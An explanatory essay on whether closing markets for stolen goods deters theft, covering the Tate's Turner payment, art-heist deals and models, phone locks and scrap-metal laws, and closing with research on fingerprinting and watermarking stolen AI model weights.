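In November 2005 the Tate insisted that "no ransom was paid", according to Artdaily's *Tate Denies Paying Ransom to Criminals For Turners* (2005). Nairne later told Bailey that the payment was a special fee for information leading to the paintings' recovery. He said it was not a ransom because nobody had threatened to destroy the paintings, and not a buyback because the police supervised it and nobody promised not to prosecute. He did not call it a reward either, because a reward is a general offer open to anyone.

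The distinction has a basis in police practice. In a passage from his book that appears in Little Green Footballs' *Paying For Information On Stolen Art*, Nairne compares rewards to the use of registered informers and contrasts both with offering to buy a stolen work back. But he adds that a reward's conditions must ensure that it does not benefit criminals involved in the robbery.

The Turner payment fits that last condition badly. A month after its denial, the Tate released its papers. It conceded that money possibly reaching the thieves was "an unavoidable and inevitable consequence" of such operations, according to BBC News' *Tate admits paying for lost works* (2005), and said it had no control over the money once Liebrucks had it. Nairne told Bailey that he did not know who received the money, but also that it was not the people who had stolen the Turners or organised the theft. It is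 hard to see how he could rule them out without knowing who received it.

Art History News' *Recovering stolen art* (2011) dismisses the Tate's description as "phooey". Liebrucks had represented the man suspected of being behind the theft, the Tate knew Liebrucks was in touch with the people holding the paintings, and no detective had tracked anything down. The critic is right about the economics, because the Tate paid on delivery of the paintings, and information that did not lead to their return would have been worth very little to it.

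Calling the payment a fee still made a legal difference, because the fee came with conditions. Official approval protected the Tate, and immunity protected Liebrucks, but whoever took the money from him could still be prosecuted. Such a payment is worth less to a criminal than the same sum with a promise of safety. The Frankfurt prosecutor had said he would try to trace the money and charge offenders, but the German police apparently never found out who received it.

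### Whether paying invites more thefts

Julian Radcliffe, chairman of the Art Loss Register, told Bailey that the Tate had paid too much and had made other recoveries harder. He accepted that nobody could prove the payment had encouraged theft, but he was certain it had not discouraged it. waldemar.tv's *Curator of the lost art* (2011) says more rudely that only a deluded thief would expect to make money from two of Turner's most famous pictures, unless he was lucky enough to deal with an ambitious British art institution.

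Evidence from the mid-twentieth century gives some support to the idea that payments do encourage theft. Shortland writes that insurers then regularly paid "finders" and asked so few questions that stealing valuable art became a profitable occupation with little risk. A thief needed only an associate to hand in the painting and collect the payment. In Shortland's account, the Art Loss Register and similar bodies ended this by using leads to help the police recover works and set up stings. It is now safe to negotiate a finder's fee only when a work has changed hands so often that nobody can trace it back to the thieves.

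That may be too kind to the Register, given how closely Shortland has worked with it. Art Hostage's *Art dispute paints a murky picture* (2016), a blog post about a legal dispute, says Radcliffe admitted to a "Balkans Strategy" of paying for stolen works even though the money might end up with the thieves. He said the strategy was meant to limit the power of foreign gangs, and he denied that reasonable people would think it dishonest. A senior French police officer accused the company of creating a dishonest market. A blog post is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the practice has changed only in degree since the days of easy payments, and Radcliffe objected mainly to the size of the Tate's deal.

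Nicita and Rizzolli use a simple model to argue that insurance itself can draw thieves towards masterpieces. Let p be a painting's open-market price and F its fame, measured as the share of people who know it, from 0 to 1. Fame rises faster and faster as the price goes up. They define resaleability as

**R = 1 − F**

and the price a thief can get on the black market as

**b = R × p**

A cheap painting is easy to resell but brings in little money, while a world-famous one is worth a great deal but is almost impossible to resell. The expected gain is highest somewhere in between, so a thief looking for profit will prefer a good painting that few people know.

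If a stolen painting is insured, the thief can also seek a ransom from the insurer. An insurer that covers a share λ of the painting's price p would rather pay any ransom below λ × p than pay the claim. With full cover (λ = 1), the thief's takings no longer fall as the painting's fame rises, so the most profitable target is a more expensive painting than it would be without insurance. With partial cover, a thief will switch from selling to ransom only if the best available ransom is larger than the best available black-market price.

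They advise museums to make their masterpieces as famous as possible and leave them uninsured. Fame ruins the resale value, and the lack of insurance signals that nobody will pay a ransom. They use this argument to defend Oslo's Munch Museum, which the press had criticised for weak security and a lack of theft insurance after robbers took its version of *The Scream* in 2004.

Nicita and Rizzolli assume, for simplicity, that the insurer pays the thief almost the full insured value. The people holding the Turners got about a tenth of the insured value. That is much more than the 1% a masterpiece might fetch from another criminal, and it could still affect what thieves choose. A 10% ransom on a $30 million painting is $3 million, as much as a thief would get by selling a $3 million painting at full price. But if only one ransom attempt in ten succeeds, the expected return drops to $300,000,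 before counting the years of waiting and the risk of arrest. Nicita and Rizzolli don't estimate the chance of success, and they give no data on whether thieves take insured paintings more often than uninsured ones.

Going without insurance may also do less than they suppose to commit a museum to refusing a ransom. By the time Liebrucks made his offer, the insurers had dropped out and the Tate owned the missing paintings itself, but it still paid. The insurance money made paying easier, but a museum with rich donors could find a few million without it.

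### Trading art for a shorter sentence

A thief in custody may care more about a shorter prison sentence than about money, and only the state can offer one. The best-known example is the 2019 robbery of the Green Vault in Dresden. The robbers took 21 pieces of jewellery, which contained over 4,300 diamonds in total and were insured for at least €113.8 million, according to Associated Press' *Germany* (2023).

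In December 2022, almost a year into the trial, the authorities recovered much of the haul in Berlin after exploratory talks about a deal. The defendants would receive lighter sentences in exchange for confessing and returning the loot, according to Associated Press' *Deal for defendants in 2019 German museum jewelry heist* (2023). In May 2023 the court sentenced five men to terms ranging from four years and four months to six years and three months for theft and arson. The presiding judge said the jewels would never have been returned without the deal, TRT World reported. Some are still missing. The recovered pieces remain badly damaged seven years after the robbery, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Juwelen-Diebstahl im Grünen Gewölbe Dresden 2019* (2026), though the museum has displayed them since 2024.

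Shortland says the Dresden thieves set a few pieces aside to negotiate with. If they planned that from the start, the prospect of leniency was part of the reason for the theft. But CoinsWeekly reports that the defendants refused to cooperate for a long time and changed their minds only when they realised how severe their sentences might be. One of them claimed he had stolen to pay for cocaine and that the group wanted to boast about the job. Defendants' explanations deserve some suspicion, but the timing of their cooperation suggests that the bargain was a fallback.

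A Dutch case shows how uncertain the discount can be. In January 2025 thieves blew open a door at the Drents Museum in Assen and took the golden helmet of Coțofenești and three gold bracelets, all on loan from Romania. Prosecutors had no evidence that anyone besides their three main suspects was involved, so they concluded that the way to find the treasure was through the suspects, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *Stolen Romanian art treasures returned to Romania* (2026). Two of the men agreed to a deal, and the helmet and two of the bracelets came back on 1 April 2026.

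In return, the Public Prosecution Service (2026) asked for 44 months for each of those two and 66 for the man who had refused. It also decided not to pursue the defendants' money, and the museum agreed not to claim damages. But the court sentenced all three to 47 months, according to *All three museum gold heist suspects jailed for 47 months* (Pascoe, 2026). *Bijna vier jaar celstraf voor plegers van kunstroof Drents Museum* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that the court took the return of the loot into account. The man who gave up nothing therefore got 19 months less than prosecutors wanted, while the two who cooperated got three months more than they had agreed. Members of another gang might conclude that they are better off letting someone else bargain, although this gang as a whole still benefited from returning the helmet.

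Deals that exchange stolen art for leniency reduce a thief's punishment if the police catch him. They don't help a thief who stays free, unless he can pass the painting to someone facing prison. Shortland argues that if criminals come to believe that returning stolen art earns leniency, its value in the underworld could rise well above a finder's fee.

### Art as collateral

According to many accounts of art crime, gangs use stolen paintings as security for loans or drug deals. A lender would hold the painting until the borrower paid, and would not need to sell it unless the borrower defaulted. But a painting is good security only if the lender could get something for it after a default. For a famous painting, that would probably be a finder's fee or a shorter prison sentence, so its value as collateral depends on someone eventually being able to make a deal with the owner or the state.

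The evidence that criminals borrow against stolen paintings is thin, and Shortland calls the claim difficult to verify. Police have found several stolen masterpieces rolled up in damp places in properties owned by senior mafia figures, but these could have been collateral, trophies or loot that the owners failed to sell. *Stolen Spencer masterpiece returned to owners*, a British government announcement about a stolen Stanley Spencer painting, describes a man who pleaded guilty to conspiracy to supply class A drugs and also admitted handling stolen goods. The case connects a stolen painting with the drug trade but does not show that anyone borrowed against it.

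Informers' stories also provide little evidence that criminals use stolen art to secure debts. Thieves stole Caravaggio's *Nativity* from Palermo in 1969, and Nicita and Rizzolli collect several accounts of its fate from former mafia members. In one, bosses displayed it at their meetings. In another, the mafia tried to sell it and failed because it was too well known. A third man said he had heard that rats and hogs ruined it in a barn and that somebody then burned it. None of these accounts mentions the painting being used to secure a debt. Some criminals have probably used art this way, given how hard such arrangements would be to observe, but there is no good basis for saying how often.

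### The Gardner Museum's unanswered reward

In 1990, thieves took 13 works from Boston's Gardner Museum, including paintings by Rembrandt and Vermeer. The museum has not recovered any of them. In January 2018 it extended its offer of $10 million for information leading to their return (Goldman 2018, *The Art of Crime*), about twice what the Tate spent on recovering the Turners.

A large payment can only work if somebody has the paintings, or knows where they are, and believes he can collect safely. The Gardner works may no longer exist, or the people who hid them may have died without telling anyone. Someone who does know where they are may be unable to explain how he knows without incriminating himself or a dangerous associate. Then a bigger reward would do less good than a go-between with immunity, like Liebrucks in Frankfurt. Nairne told Bailey in 2011 that controlled fees like the Tate's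 offered hope in long-running cases, "possibly even" the Gardner theft, but nobody has returned the paintings in the 15 years since.

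## Whether unsaleable goods are stolen less

As far as is publicly known, the thieves never made any money from the Gardner theft. Shutting stolen goods out of the market can make a theft unprofitable without preventing it. Stories of unsold Rembrandts and Renoirs support only the claim about profit, because they all involve thefts that happened. Testing whether closing the market prevents theft requires comparing theft rates for goods that thieves can and can't sell, or for one kind of good before and after its market closes.

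### What museum thieves want

Profit was the most common motive in the 40 museum thefts from 1990 to 2022 that Clopés and Balcells compiled, even though stolen art is hard to sell. Thieves acted for profit in 45% of cases, on commission in 10% and out of love for the art in 12.5%. In about a third, the motive was something else or unknown. If the difficulty of selling deterred nearly everyone who wanted money, we would expect fewer of the remaining thieves to be after profit. But nobody knows how many more profit-seekers there would be if paintings were easy to sell, so the 45% figure doesn't show whether that difficulty reduces theft.

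Clopés and Balcells found their cases by searching Google and Google Scholar for phrases such as "museum heists" together with the name of each continent. They worked mostly in English, with some Dutch, Italian and Spanish sources, and kept only details on which several sources agreed. They left out thefts from private houses and churches. Seven in ten of the thefts took place in Europe, and Clopés and Balcells warn against generalising from their cases to museums everywhere.

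Owners got everything back in 44.7% of cases, some of it in 15.8% and nothing in 39.5%. These percentages match 17, 6 and 15 cases out of 38, so a single case moves them by almost three points. Even so, recovery was much more common than other estimates suggest. *Why Are There So Many Art Thefts* (Chen and Regan, 2016) puts the recovery rate for all stolen art at about 10%, and Shortland and Shortland's figure is 2 to 6%.

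Most of the difference probably comes from the way Clopés and Balcells searched. A search for art heists brings up famous ones, and dealers recognise famous works and detectives keep looking for them. A recovery also brings more news stories, which make the theft easier to find years later. Most art thefts are from private homes, and Chen and Regan note that victims are often reluctant to go to the police. Clopés and Balcells also count thefts, whereas the 10% refers to works, so in their figures a museum that recovers its one stolen painting offsets another that loses twenty.

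Clopés and Balcells attribute the persistence of art theft partly to thieves' ignorance of the registers. They also found that thieves were caught mostly when they tried to sell, rather than through camera identification. The thieves were evidently less prepared to sell the art than to steal it.

The argument is plausible, but Clopés and Balcells infer the thieves' ignorance rather than measure it. A burglar who knew about the registers and decided to steal something else would not appear in a sample of museum thefts, so the thieves who do appear are bound to look ignorant or reckless. Not all the thieves were amateurs, either, since in 27.5% of the cases they had a direct connection to organised crime, and in another 17.5% investigators suspected one.

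### Parma and Rotterdam

The March 2026 theft from the Magnani Rocca Foundation, near Parma, fits the account of thieves who can steal paintings but not sell them. NPR's *A good – and bad – week for Italy's art police and museum security* (2026) reports that the gang broke down a fence with a tractor and that two masked burglars were in and out in under three minutes. They took a Cézanne, a Renoir and a Matisse, which ABC News' *Italian police recover stolen Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse paintings worth millions* (2026) values at €6 million, €3 million and €20,000 respectively.

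Almost five months later, the police found all three works in a television box in the storage room of a Parma home, according to Artlyst's *Stolen Cézanne Renoir And Matisse Recovered In Parma Five Arrested*. Prosecutors were investigating nine Moldovans, who the police said were experienced thieves but knew too little about the art market to sell the works. However, a gang waiting for attention to fade might also have stored the works there. The Matisse was an aquatint, a kind of print that normally exists in several copies, so it was probably the easiest of the three to sell and by far the cheapest.

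The police announced the recovery on Friday 14 August. The following evening, during a religious festival, thieves took four panels by the Renaissance painter Antonello da Messina from a museum in his native city. Apollo's *Four Antonello da Messina works stolen from Sicilian museum* (2026) reports that the theft took two or three minutes and mentions suspicions of Mafia involvement. Arena (2026), in *Già recuperata un'opere d'arte di Antonello da Messina*, reported the next morning that one work had already been recovered. No dealer in Italy would buy the panels. If the Mafia did arrange the theft, it is unlikely to have been unaware of this, and the thieves may have wanted the panels for another purpose, such as bargaining with the state.

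Stolen goods that nobody will buy are also dangerous to keep, because they are evidence. In 2012 thieves took seven works from the Kunsthal in Rotterdam. Clopés and Balcells write that Olga Dogaru, the mother of one of the thieves, burned all seven to protect her son from prosecution. The headline of the news report they cite mentions only "remains of paintings" in the ashes, so some of the works may have survived. When police arrested Stéphane Breitwieser, who stole for his own enjoyment, his mother and girlfriend threw much of his collection into a canal. Excluding stolen works from the market can therefore make the outcome worse for the owner if it fails to prevent the theft, since a thief with a buyer has a reason to look after the painting.

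### How a weaker black market can lead to more theft

Chen and Regan reach a more surprising conclusion from a three-step model in which the museum also reacts to the black market.

1. The museum chooses low or high security. High security costs more and makes a theft likelier to fail.
2. The thief sees what the museum has chosen and decides whether to steal.
3. If the theft succeeds, the museum either leaves the recovery to the police or buys the work back privately. The cost of buying it back depends on what the thief could get for it on the black market.

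It is easiest to start with the last step. Let W be the work's open-market value, B its black-market price and a the chance that the police recover it. Relying on the police costs the museum (1 − a) × W on average, and buying the work back costs B. The museum will negotiate whenever

**B < (1 − a) × W**

If the police recover one work in ten and the black-market price is a tenth of the open value or less, negotiation is far cheaper. The thief, looking ahead to that payment, steals if

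**(1 − f) × B > d + f × J**

where f is the chance that the attempt fails, d is what it costs him and J is the punishment expressed in money. The museum can work this out too. With low security, a determined thief will cost it (1 − f) × B on average, so it pays for better security only if that saves more than it costs.

In an invented example, a painting is worth $10 million. Under low security, an attempt to steal it costs the thief $20,000 and fails 20% of the time. Under high security, an attempt costs him $100,000 and fails 60% of the time. Punishment is as bad for him as losing $500,000. High security costs the museum $480,000 more than low security.

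| Black-market price | Museum's average loss if a thief tries under low security | Museum's choice | Thief's expected gain | Theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $640,000 | High security | −$80,000 | No |
| $400,000 | $320,000 | Low security | +$200,000 | Yes |
| $100,000 | $80,000 | Low security | −$40,000 | No |

When a crackdown on the black market halves the painting's price from $800,000 to $400,000, the museum stops paying for good security, and the thief, who had been staying away, steals the painting. He loses interest in a badly guarded museum only when the price falls much further. Better detective work can backfire in the same way, because a museum that expects the police to recover its paintings spends less to guard them. Chen and Regan find that subsidies for security and heavier penalties do not have this drawback.

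The result depends on buy-back prices falling along with black-market prices, which is doubtful. The Tate paid about a tenth of its Turners' value, probably far more than another criminal would have. If owners pay the usual tenth regardless of what other criminals would offer, a crackdown on the black market neither makes them careless nor makes ransom less attractive to thieves.

The model also assumes that the thief knows the price. Someone who wrongly expected $1 million would still rob the badly guarded museum in the bottom row of the table. If Clopés and Balcells are right about what thieves know, the problem Chen and Regan describe gets worse, because the museum cuts its security while the thief still expects a high price. But real museums have other reasons to guard their collections. Few owners would lend to a museum that had lost a masterpiece through poor security. Chen and Regan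 give no data on whether museums cut their security when stolen art becomes harder to sell.

### Stolen phones after Apple's lock

The art trade tightened its checks gradually, and there is no reliable count of thefts before and after. Apple's lock for stolen iPhones, by contrast, has a known start date of September 2013, when the company added Activation Lock to the phone's software. An owner could then disable a stolen phone remotely, and nobody could reactivate it without the owner's Apple ID and password. A year later Apple made the lock standard on the iPhone 6, so thieves could assume that a new iPhone had it.

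In 2014, robberies of iPhones fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and robberies of all mobile phones fell by 27% and 16% respectively, according to AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015). In London, the monthly number of stolen phones halved from September 2013, which meant 20,000 fewer victims a year. William Bratton, New York's police commissioner, called the timing "no coincidence".

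Bratton may well be right, but the figures came from New York's attorney general, San Francisco's district attorney and London's mayor, who led a joint campaign for such locks and had an interest in showing that the locks worked. Their before-and-after comparisons did not account for changes in policing or in street robbery generally.

The larger fall for iPhones is the best evidence that the lock mattered, since a general decline in robbery should have affected all phones about equally. But some thieves may have switched to stealing other makes. AFP does not give the iPhone's earlier share of phone robberies in the two American cities. If it was more than about two thirds, the reported percentages imply that robberies of other phones rose. If it was half, robberies of other phones fell by about 14% in San Francisco and 7% in New York. Other phones are an imperfect comparison anyway, because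 Samsung introduced a similar lock for one of its phones in 2014.

Phone theft in London has since risen again, and police have traced large numbers of stolen handsets to China. A thief can also sell a phone that nobody can unlock to someone who will break it up for its screen and other parts.

Locking a stolen phone stops the thief from using it as well as reselling it. A thief who couldn't sell stolen model weights could still run them, unless the developer had found a way to lock them.

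### Scrap metal in England and Wales

In one case from Clopés and Balcells's collection, thieves used a crane to lift a two-ton Henry Moore sculpture onto a flatbed truck, and British police later concluded that someone had melted it down. A stolen Moore is very hard to sell as art, but its metal can be sold like any other scrap, in a market that art registers do not cover.

Metal theft in England and Wales had become a serious problem by 2011. *An evaluation of government/law enforcement interventions aimed at reducing metal theft* (Morgan, Hoare and Byron, 2015) reports that these thefts rose by more than 300% in about two years, roughly in line with the price of copper. Thieves took railway cable, church roofs and power lines. Since nobody can recognise a length of stripped copper as stolen, the authorities set out to identify the people selling it.

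In January 2012 police in the North East of England began Operation Tornado, and the rest of England and Wales had joined in stages by September. Participating scrap dealers asked for identification at every cash sale and kept copies for a year. In December 2012 the government banned cash payments for scrap, and in October 2013 a new Act introduced stricter licensing.

The idea came partly from the criminologist Ronald Clarke, who argued that the volume of theft depends mainly on how easily thieves can dispose of a product. Habitual thieves probably commit a large share of all thefts, and people who live by stealing have to sell what they take. Morgan and colleagues cite research that found each additional scrap dealer in an area was associated with 12% more metal thefts from the railway. But dealers might set up where metal is plentiful.

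Morgan and colleagues used monthly records of thefts from electricity and telephone networks, which made up about 6% of metal thefts but around a quarter of their cost. Thefts averaged 47 per region per month before the new rules and just under 24 afterwards. Copper prices were falling from their 2011 peak when the rules came in, so this comparison alone would overstate the rules' effect. The researchers therefore allowed for copper prices, other kinds of theft, fixed differences between regions and the trend over time.

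| Comparison | Estimated fall in metal theft |
|---|---|
| Before and after, no allowances (Morgan and colleagues) | About 50% |
| Allowing for prices, other theft, region and trend (Morgan and colleagues) | About 38% |
| Also allowing the trend to change when the rules began (Morgan and colleagues) | About 30% |
| Police areas that started early compared with late starters (Kirchmaier and colleagues) | About 35% |

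The headline estimate of 30% has a margin of error running from roughly 14% to 48%. It is less solid than it seems, because it describes the effect only at the moment the rules began. In the same calculation, the effect shrinks by 2.3 thefts a month from then on. Taken literally, this means the benefit would have gone after about six months. Morgan and colleagues interpret this part of the result as showing that thefts fell faster after the rules began, but its sign indicates the opposite. An alternative version, using only companies that reported thefts every month, does support their interpretation. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on how one models the underlying trend.

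Operation Tornado's staggered start provides better evidence. When copper prices rose again in early 2012, railway thefts stayed low in the areas that had already joined, while the other areas had another spike that lasted until they joined too.

Kirchmaier, Machin and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Prices, Policing and Policy* (2018), using railway police records up to the end of August. They compared the 33 police areas that started before the summer with the ten that started in September. Thefts in the two groups had followed similar trends until the end of 2011. After that, monthly thefts fell from 0.032 to 0.020 per 10,000 people in the early group, but only slightly in the late group. They also found that when scrap prices rose by 1%, thefts rose by more than 1%, which means that metal thieves respond strongly to the resale price.

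Scotland did not join Operation Tornado, and the new laws did not apply there. In the energy companies' records, thefts in Scotland rose in 2013 while those in England and Wales stayed low. Some thieves may have gone north, which would make Scotland a misleading comparison, because each theft that moved across the border would both lower the English count and raise the Scottish one. In the railway police's records, however, the Scottish trend looks much like the English one. Morgan and colleagues suggest that only the more organised thieves, who go after expensive power cable, travelled to Scotland, but they could not test this.

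None of these studies isolates the effect of closing the market. Operation Tornado came with police enforcement, and a seller who has to show a passport is more likely to be caught as well as less likely to make a sale. In the journal version of their paper, Kirchmaier, Machin and colleagues (2020) attribute the rise and fall of metal theft to a combination of prices, policing and the new law. They criticise Morgan and colleagues for not separating Operation Tornado from the Act that followed. They also found that scrap dealers' turnover fell after the Act, though they concede that extra paperwork could have caused this even if it prevented no thefts.

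The fall in metal theft lasted, except on the railways. The Home Office's *Scrap Metal Dealers Act 2013 Post Implementation Review* (2022) reports that recorded metal thefts fell from 62,075 in the year to March 2013 to 15,947 in the year to March 2020, although theft as a whole rose for part of that period. Thefts of railway infrastructure recorded by the railway police fell from 488 to 77 by 2017, but then rose to 691 by 2020. More active policing or different recording may explain some of that rise. The Home Office does not claim that the Act caused the whole decline in metal theft, since it did not study metal prices or export demand in detail.

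St. Louis had a similar experience after it limited anonymous cash sales of certain scrap metals. Metal theft there fell by 50%, while burglary fell by 15%, according to a study described by Morgan and colleagues.

### When exclusion deters

The phone and metal figures are imperfect, but together they make it likely that closing a market can prevent many thefts. It seems to have worked less well for museums. A closed market can deter only thieves who know about it in advance, and the obvious difference is in how they find out. Someone who steals cable for a living visits scrapyards often, and under Operation Tornado the yards put up posters explaining the identification rules, so he would know about them after one visit. A museum burglar may try to sell a masterpiece only once, so he learns that nobody will buy it after he has already stolen it.

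The thief also has to want money. A lack of buyers would not have deterred Breitwieser, who wasn't selling the paintings he stole. Almost nobody steals railway cable to keep it, which is one reason not to expect a 30 or 35% fall in metal theft to carry over to other goods.

Finally, the rules must reach every buyer. Even if every scrap dealer in England demanded identification, thieves could still sell in Scotland, and American and British phone locks did not stop a parts dealer in China from buying stolen phones. Thieves who depend on a distant buyer normally have to get the goods there, which costs money and gives the police another chance to catch them. Stolen weights are much easier to move, since a buyer on another continent can receive a copy over the internet.

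## How stolen weights can be recognised

Two models trained separately end up with different weights. Somebody who has both the original file and a suspected copy can therefore recognise the copy at least as reliably as a dealer recognises a Vermeer, often even after other people have altered it. They need both files because nobody can tell anything just by looking at billions of numbers. The suspected copy can be hard to get, since a thief who sells access to a stolen model over the internet gives customers only its answers.

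The general character of a model's answers is a poor guide to its origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of several public models. CodeLlama, a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two separately trained models did. So recognising a model takes a test, whereas any informed person would know a famous painting on sight.

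Such tests look for a model fingerprint, a feature of the weights or answers that identifies a model and its modified copies. Some fingerprints arise on their own during training, while the owner has to add others. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) lists five requirements for a good fingerprint: the owner can read it reliably, it does not make the model worse, it survives changes to the model, outsiders cannot easily find it, and unrelated models do not have it. If an unrelated model does have the fingerprint, the owner may accuse an innocent developer.

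What an examiner can compare depends on how much access the suspect gives.

| Access | What the examiner compares | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| The file | The weights themselves | A closer resemblance than separately trained models have |
| Answers and their probabilities | The probability the model gives to chosen texts | Unusually high probabilities for texts the owner used as a mark |
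| Answers alone | The wording or pattern of the answers | The expected answers, far more often than an unrelated model gives them |

### Comparing the files

The simplest check uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's entire contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so an exact copy is easy to recognise. But any change to the weights changes the hash, as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out, and people change weights for ordinary reasons. They train a model further to suit a particular job (fine-tuning), remove parts of it to save computing power (pruning), store its weights less precisely (quantization) or average them with another model's (merging).

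Zhu and colleagues' test tolerates a great deal of further training. It relies on the fact that training starts from random numbers, so the thousands of small computing units in each layer of a model take on their roles by chance. Unit 7 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 7 in a model that somebody trained separately. The test has three steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each unit in the first with the most similar unit in the second, using every unit once.
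2. Check the order of the pairs. If one model derives from the other, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the order is random.
3. Calculate how often chance alone would produce an order at least this regular, and combine the results for all the layers into a single probability.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same structure. For each of the 69 related pairs, the probability was negligible, often too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

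They also trained two models on the same data, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. The test did not mistake one model for a copy of the other. If it had, any developer who used the same public text as a rival would be at risk of a false accusation. Across four versions of the test and four stages of training, the lowest of the 16 probabilities was 0.027, which is unremarkable for the lowest of 16.

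These exact probabilities hold only if nobody has tried to disguise the weights. For disguised weights, Zhu and colleagues built a second test, which compares the activity inside the two models as they process text. It still matched a model to its parent after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. But the test has no mathematical guarantee, and they concede that nobody can list every possible disguise in advance.

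These methods do not detect distillation. A distilled model can start from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) also say in *modelDNA* that comparing weights cannot detect distillation.

Comparing two files is also easier than searching for a copy among all published models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held 2.9 million in July 2026, and more than 60% had no stated parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical small model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. They compared each of 15 models with eight possible parents. The program picked the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight, and made no false matches among the 107 unrelated pairs.

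No errors in 107 attempts is a good result, but the true error rate could still be almost 3%. Even a rate of one in a thousand would produce about 2,900 false matches if a single stolen model were compared with everything on Hugging Face. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a program can make, so they report a match only when the estimated probability is at least 90%, and they describe anything between 50 and 90% as suggestive.

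Merging leaves a surprisingly clear trace. Most methods of merging produce something close to a weighted average of the parents, so the sampled weights of the merged model, *y*, are roughly

**y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …**

where the *x*s are the same samples from each parent and the αs are the proportions, which add up to one. If the parents are among the candidates, an examiner can solve for the proportions. In one merge with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered them to within 0.011. A stolen model that somebody had blended with others could therefore show up as a measurable share of the result.

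Newer methods mostly work well too. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear separation between related and unrelated models after fine-tuning, quantization and pruning. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several methods and finds that their reliability varies from model to model. One worked after quantization on most models but was unstable on OLMo-2-7b. An owner would be wise to test a method on altered copies of its own model before relying on it.

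### Finding out which copy leaked

A fingerprint can show that a file came from a particular model, but the developer may keep that model on many servers and share it with several partners. The developer can tell which copy leaked only if it had put a different weight watermark (a hidden mark in the weights) in each copy.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a mark of this kind in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. The mark is a 128-bit message that records a time and a place, such as a data centre or server. They convert the message into a longer code that tolerates some errors, then spread the code across one layer by slightly changing randomly chosen weights, which takes a tenth of a second. After they trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the code's bits were wrong, and they recovered the whole message.

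That test involved very little further training. The Llama 2 descendant that Zhu and colleagues still recognised had gone through about 600,000 times as much. Brown and colleagues also did not test whether the mark survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. The mark is still worth adding, since it takes little effort and a thief has to know about it before trying to remove it.

A mark would have helped trace the Mistral leak of January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu-70B to Hugging Face, and Zhu and colleagues later confirmed that it derived from Llama 2. But many companies had built on Llama 2, so this did not reveal whose model it was. According to a survey by Xu and colleagues, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, identified it as an internal model that an employee of a business partner had made public. Mistral could have confirmed that the model was its own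 by comparing the upload with its own file. If each partner's copy had carried a different mark, Mistral could also have told from the upload alone which partner it came from.

### Using the probabilities behind the answers

Some online services return both the model's answer and the probability it gave each word. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) uses these probabilities to check whether a suspect model was trained on texts that the owner chose as a mark.

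The owner takes 100 ordinary news texts and gives the model some extra training on them. The owner also trains a second model, the reference model, on 1,000 other texts of the same kind. To test a suspect service, the owner makes several slightly reworded versions of each of the 100 texts and looks up the probability of every version. A model that has memorised a text usually gives the original wording a clearly higher probability than the rewordings. For each text, the owner calculates

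*gap = log-probability of the original − average log-probability of the rewordings*

*signal = gap in the suspect model − gap in the reference model*

The second line corrects for texts full of common phrases, to which any model assigns a high probability. Without this correction, an owner may conclude that a model has memorised the marked texts when they merely contain common phrases. In one set of trials after further training, the test recognised 76 to 79% of marked texts with the correction and 12 to 16% without it.

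A text counts as recognised if its signal exceeds a threshold that no more than 5% of unfamiliar texts exceed. About five texts in 100 should therefore count as recognised for an unmarked model, compared with 97 to 100 for the eight marked models.

After further training, the results ranged from 15 to 98 texts. If the texts are independent of each other, an unmarked model would reach 15 by chance about once in 7,000 trials. That is enough to justify a closer look, but an owner would want more evidence before accusing somebody publicly.

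### Using the answers alone

If a service returns only text, the owner can check whether its answers contain something that no other model should know. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented two families, six people in all, and gave each person an occupation, character traits, habits and relatives. They wrote more than 300 short stories about them and trained the model on these stories. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each story and measures how many word sequences its continuation shares with the real second half. The owner also runs this test with texts that were not part of this training material.

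The final score is the chance that a randomly chosen family story gets a closer continuation than a randomly chosen other text. A score of 100% means the two groups separate perfectly, and 50% is no better than chance. All three marked models scored 100%, while an unmarked one scored 55%.

| Condition of the model | EverTracer: marked texts recognised | KinGuard: separation score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | About 5% | 55% |
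| Marked and unchanged | 97–100% | 100% |
| After further training | 15–98% | 62–100% |
| After pruning | 13–72% | Not reported |
| After merging | Still detectable when the marked model is a tenth of the mix | Near 100% |

The two columns use different scales, and KinGuard's low scores are weaker evidence than they look. A score of 62% is only seven points above the unmarked model's, and the paper reports only one unmarked control, which does not show how often an unrelated model would score as high. The paper also compares these scores with the success rates of rival methods, which makes KinGuard look better than it should because its scores start from 50% and theirs from about zero.

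The models in both studies had about seven or eight billion weights. Large current models have far more. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the AI coding tools company Cursor, gives a figure of 1.04 trillion for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A larger model may well hold a mark better, because it has more room to store one, but neither study tested this.

Owners can also make a mark last by spreading it over many answers. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), the owner reads a code from the pattern of a model's answers and uses error correction, so the mark does not depend on any one answer. Nearly every bit of the code survived further training on three sets of instructions. The code also held up well when the researchers removed a moderate share of the model, though the damage grew as they removed more.

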